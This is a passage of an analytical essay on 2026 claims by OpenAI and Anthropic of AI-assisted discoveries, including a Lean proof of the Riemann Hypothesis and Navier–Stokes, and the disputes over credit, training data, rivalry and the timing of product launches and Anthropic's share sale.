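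The Standard Model describes the known particles and the forces between them, except gravity. To define such a theory exactly, physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. This is hard for the Standard Model because the weak nuclear force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and simple grids produce unwanted extra particles. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to turn an idea for such a grid into a detailed proof. The general-purpose model's claimed contribution is smaller here than in the other mathematical claims.

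The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the prime numbers, which can be divided only by themselves and one. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula for counting them is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, it limits how far off the formula can be, however large the numbers get. Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, claims that he and Claude proved it. He published 17 million lines of Lean code and no ordinary proof, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

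### The enzyme system and the unpublished research of customers

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so it is much harder to settle whether Anthropic discovered anything new in September. Its researchers had about 950 agents search genetic databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. After 21 hours, one agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes, also has a repeating pattern, so Anthropic suggested that the new system might lead to another gene-editing tool. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing (carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

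Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing. For three of those years they had used Claude to write code and draft papers, and had shared key findings with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those findings, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists could not see them. It accepted that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed credit only for connecting it with the repeating pattern. Mestre said his group had made that connection more than a year earlier.

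NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concludes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Two groups often make the same discovery independently, and he has not shown how his findings could have reached the agents. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing the exact prompts and letting an outsider inspect its training data.

Buckmaster had raised the same worry about OpenAI nearly three weeks earlier. He and Alpöge had kept drafts of their work on fluids in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*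 that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but its Euler solution does not. Both groups were building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, which could explain the similarity.

### How rivals answered one another

Sam Altman said OpenAI started on the Navier–Stokes problem because it had heard rumours that the models of its competitor Anthropic had solved a major problem, and "We were curious if ours could do it too" (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)). The rumours were wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem, which is not a Millennium problem, and Alpöge was working on it in a personal capacity. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing within a week, more than the Millennium Prize for solving Navier–Stokes.

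The pressure also affected Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had planned to spend longer on a readable version of their work but rushed it out on the night of 7 September after learning that OpenAI knew about it. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, calling it "AI slop". He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Whoever is right about the conversations, both sides published sooner than they otherwise would have, which made their papers harder to read.

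Both companies also worked on the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann Hypothesis. Anthropic announced progress on it in August, and OpenAI's October manuscripts included another partial result. Alpöge published his proof in a November note, where he praised OpenAI's "good taste" in mathematics and said its earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall". Google, which had gained more scientific prestige than either company, made none of the claims in the table.

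This is the best evidence so far that a scientific result, or a rumour of one, can make a frontier developer move faster. But OpenAI ran an existing model, which it had begun training on 28 August, four days before it heard the rumours, so they cannot have caused the training. If the computing cost $5 million, that is 0.5 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. To show that the claims intensified the race itself, one would need evidence that a developer trained its next model sooner, or made it larger, because of a rival's theorem, and no company has said that it did.

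### Why this prestige differs from AlphaFold's

A university group built a system much like AlphaFold 2, but a university mathematician couldn't have matched OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, because nobody outside the company could run the model it used. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and raised concerns that included open access to research tools. The prestige of such a result therefore adds to the prize in Tullock's contest.

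Outsiders can still compete for this prestige. Buckmaster needed only access to products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, worked without AI for almost 12 years on his own proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. His draft of about 900 pages appeared a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, and if experts find it sound, he will win some of the same prestige.

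Rivals can also learn more about a general-purpose model from a theorem than they could from AlphaFold, because OpenAI proved its theorem with a model meant for many kinds of work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything a computer can test, including improvements to AI itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing the proof to a company announcing a stockpile of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI considers the possibility that skill at mathematics and coding may not carry over to much else, such as planning a wedding. Rivals can react before they know which view is right.

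AlphaFold was easier to judge in one respect, because the CASP organisers set the test, while OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own problems and dates. OpenAI disclosed that it had tried all six Millennium problems and solved one, which is more detail than most announcements include.

### Product launches and Anthropic's share sale

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof five days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and used the post to tell readers what to expect from its next models. Alpöge's announcement came two days after the November round of flagship releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These dates would be more telling if launches were rare. Suppose a company releases an important model every eight weeks. A claim made on a random day then has a one-in-four chance of falling within a week of a launch. With five claims, the chance that at least one does so is

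1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

so some coincidences are to be expected even if nobody planned them.

Anthropic's stock market listing is a better test, because it happened only once. The company announced the enzyme system while investors expected the company to go public at a value of up to $2 trillion. On the same day, Dario Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that AI could bring profound progress against disease. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Some investors therefore acted on a preliminary result, but selling other companies' shares is not the same as paying more for Anthropic's.

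*Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) dates Alpöge's Riemann announcement to the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, though it is a repost and so a weak source for the trading date. Alpöge wrote that the proof had come together late the previous Sunday, that he had asked Amodei whether he could announce it, and that "there was a constraint to respect". He did not explain the constraint, but it may have been the legal limits on what companies can publicise while they sell shares.

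Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation. The order of events supports him on the offer price, because Anthropic would have done better to announce the proof before the sale if it had wanted to raise the price of the new shares. But employees who kept their shares could still gain from good news afterwards.

### Whether the discoveries would have come anyway

Defenders of these projects can reply that the results are valuable regardless of who was competing, and that the companies would have published them even without rivals. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes every result that assumed it a theorem. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposed a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve a certain kind of problem, reopens questions in fields from biology to database management. OpenAI had a new model to evaluate and would surely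 have tried it on hard mathematics at some point. DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 and won the 2020 CASP competition when no competitor was close.

Most of the claims are persuasive, but the discoveries vary in practical value. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes the Navier-Stokes problem as having no clear practical value, and nothing on the list yet compares in usefulness with a free database of 200 million protein structures. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) points out that a proof used to both convince and explain, because people could check it only by following the reasoning. A proof with 17 million lines of Lean can make them certain that a theorem is true without explaining why.

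Rivalry probably changed the timing and quality of the work more than what the companies eventually discovered. Without the rumours, OpenAI might have tried Navier–Stokes some weeks later, and Buckmaster and Alpöge would have finished their write-up. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that AI companies were publishing papers almost nobody could read while keeping other details secret. OpenAI wrote in its Navier–Stokes post that AI might require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

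The disputes may also make scientists more careful about using these models. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a blog post that quotes The New York Times at length, reports that Masullo avoided AI partly because he did not trust it with his ideas. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, said a model might produce a proof without giving due credit. Conrad also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Frontier developers want researchers to bring them unsolved problems, but researchers now have a reason to keep their best unpublished results to themselves.
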